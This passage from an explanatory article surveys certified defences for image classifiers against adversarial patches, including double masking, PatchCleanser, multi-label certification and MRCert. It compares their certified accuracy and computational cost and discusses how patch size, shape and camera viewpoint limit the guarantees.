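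A variant of double masking keeps the same certificate and needs at most 71 runs. It takes two masks that led to different labels, applies both at once, and discards the mask whose label doesn't match the result. It repeats this until only one label is left. On a certified image, the mask that hides the patch is never discarded, because adding any other mask still gives the correct label. The variant is slightly less accurate on clean images. *PatchCURE* (2023) extends double masking by allowing the masks to cover a network's intermediate features instead of the pixels.

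Lyu and colleagues propose using only one round of masks, placed so that every possible patch is hidden by several of them (six in their main tests). If the classifier's labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the procedure outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the most common one. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 percentage points above *PatchCleanser*.

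However, their four theorems cover how many masks hide the patch, but not whether the voting rule gives the right answer. By their formula, a 2% patch requires 1,176 masks. Suppose six of these hide the patch and give the correct label, "dog", while the other 1,170 give "cat". The rule outputs "dog" because that label appears exactly six times. But if the patch fails to fool the classifier under one of the other masks, "dog" appears seven times and the rule outputs "cat". A slightly less effective patch would defeat the defence, even if the classifier labels the unpatched image correctly under every mask. The figure of 75.5% shouldn't count as certified accuracy without a proof that covers the vote.

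The method also needs more runs than double masking at these settings, 1,176 compared with 666. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that the number of runs their method needs grows only linearly with the number of masks, while for double masking it can grow quadratically. The number for the 71-run variant also grows linearly.

One round of masks can support a weaker guarantee. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask, any patch that causes a wrong label also causes a disagreement, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label. The system can then raise an alarm. The Minority Reports defence of McCoyd and colleagues uses this idea. *PatchCleanser* reports that it reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% on ImageNet, a figure that includes cases where the system only detects the attack. An attacker could force an alarm every time, which might be acceptable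 at a staffed checkpoint but not in a driverless car.

### Images with several objects

The proofs so far assume one correct label per image. Jacob and colleagues extend them to classifiers that list every kind of object in a scene. They treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and apply double masking to each.

They also use the fact that one patch can't be in two places. Suppose the answers for "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only to patches in the bottom left corner, and the answer for "people" only to patches near the top. None of the three gets a certificate on its own, but an attacker with one patch can remove at most two of them, so at least one will remain on the list. This calculation uses a map of vulnerable positions for each category, which is based on what the mask tests can prove, not on how much the confidence falls.

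On clean images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 categories, the undefended classifier had an average precision of 91.1% and the defended one 85.3%. Certifying each category separately gave a score of 41.8% against a patch covering 2% of the image, and accounting for the patch's position raised it to 44.9%. The paper attributes much of the gap between clean and certified scores to objects small enough for a mask to hide. Reducing the number of masks from 36 to 16 lowered scores by at most 2 points.

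### Images that already have a patch

An evaluator checks these certificates on clean images, but a system in use doesn't know whether its input is clean. It could check whether all the two-mask labels match the unmasked one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that a successful attack on a certified image can't pass this check, because the unmasked label is wrong and the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label.

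Their solution uses the fact that an attacked image and its clean original differ only inside the patch, so restoring the original pixels counts as applying another patch. If the output is provably the same for every image that differs from the input by one patch, it must also be the same for the clean original. Some of these images differ from the original in two places, so the method needs combinations of up to four masks.

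This stronger guarantee covers fewer images. For a 16 × 16 patch, the method can certify 38.7% of clean ImageNet photographs together with all their patched versions. For a 32 × 32 patch, it can certify 15.6%. When 500 photographs were attacked with the smaller patch, the method returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of those that fooled the undefended classifier, while *PatchCURE* did so for none of them.

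Such a certificate means that the patch hasn't changed the procedure's output, but the output may still be wrong, because the system might misclassify even the clean image. The certificate also depends on the input having at most one patch of the stated size.

The table compares the methods for a patch covering about 2% of the image. Jacob and colleagues' scores are average precision on MS-COCO, and the others are accuracy on ImageNet. All four methods use vision transformers.

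| Method | Clean score (%) | Certified score (%) | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PatchCleanser* | 83.9 | 62.1 | 36 to 666 runs |
| Lyu and colleagues | 84.5 | 75.5 (no proof for the vote) | 1,176 runs |
| Jacob and colleagues | 85.3 | 44.9 | 36 masks, with predictions shared across categories |
| Zhou and colleagues | 81.3 | 39.5 for clean inputs | About 2.4 seconds to certify |

### Other patches and other views

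A certificate is valid only for patches that fit under one of the masks, so the defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance. A larger maximum lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* certified 66.4% of photographs against a 1% patch, 46.1% against an 8% patch and 20.5% against a patch covering a quarter of the image.

This matters for physical patches, whose size in the image changes with distance. A sticker that fills 2% of a camera image fills about 8% when the camera is half as far away. A certificate for 2% patches would no longer apply, although the object would also appear larger, which might make it easier to recognise under masks.

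The patch's shape also matters, because a long, thin strip can have a small area and still stick out from under a square mask. *PatchCleanser* used six mask shapes to cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image. On 500 photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for square patches only.

Hiding two patches takes two masks, and the second round adds two more. With 36 basic masks, there are 66,711 combinations of up to four masks, about 100 times as many as for one patch. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against a single 2% patch.

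The proof also requires every pixel outside the patch to stay the same. If a sticker casts a shadow beyond its edge, the shadow counts as part of the patch and has to fit under the same mask. Moving the camera changes the clean image, so a certificate for a front view of a sign doesn't cover a side view. An evaluator can run the 666 tests on unpatched photographs taken from each distance and angle, and report certified accuracy separately for each.
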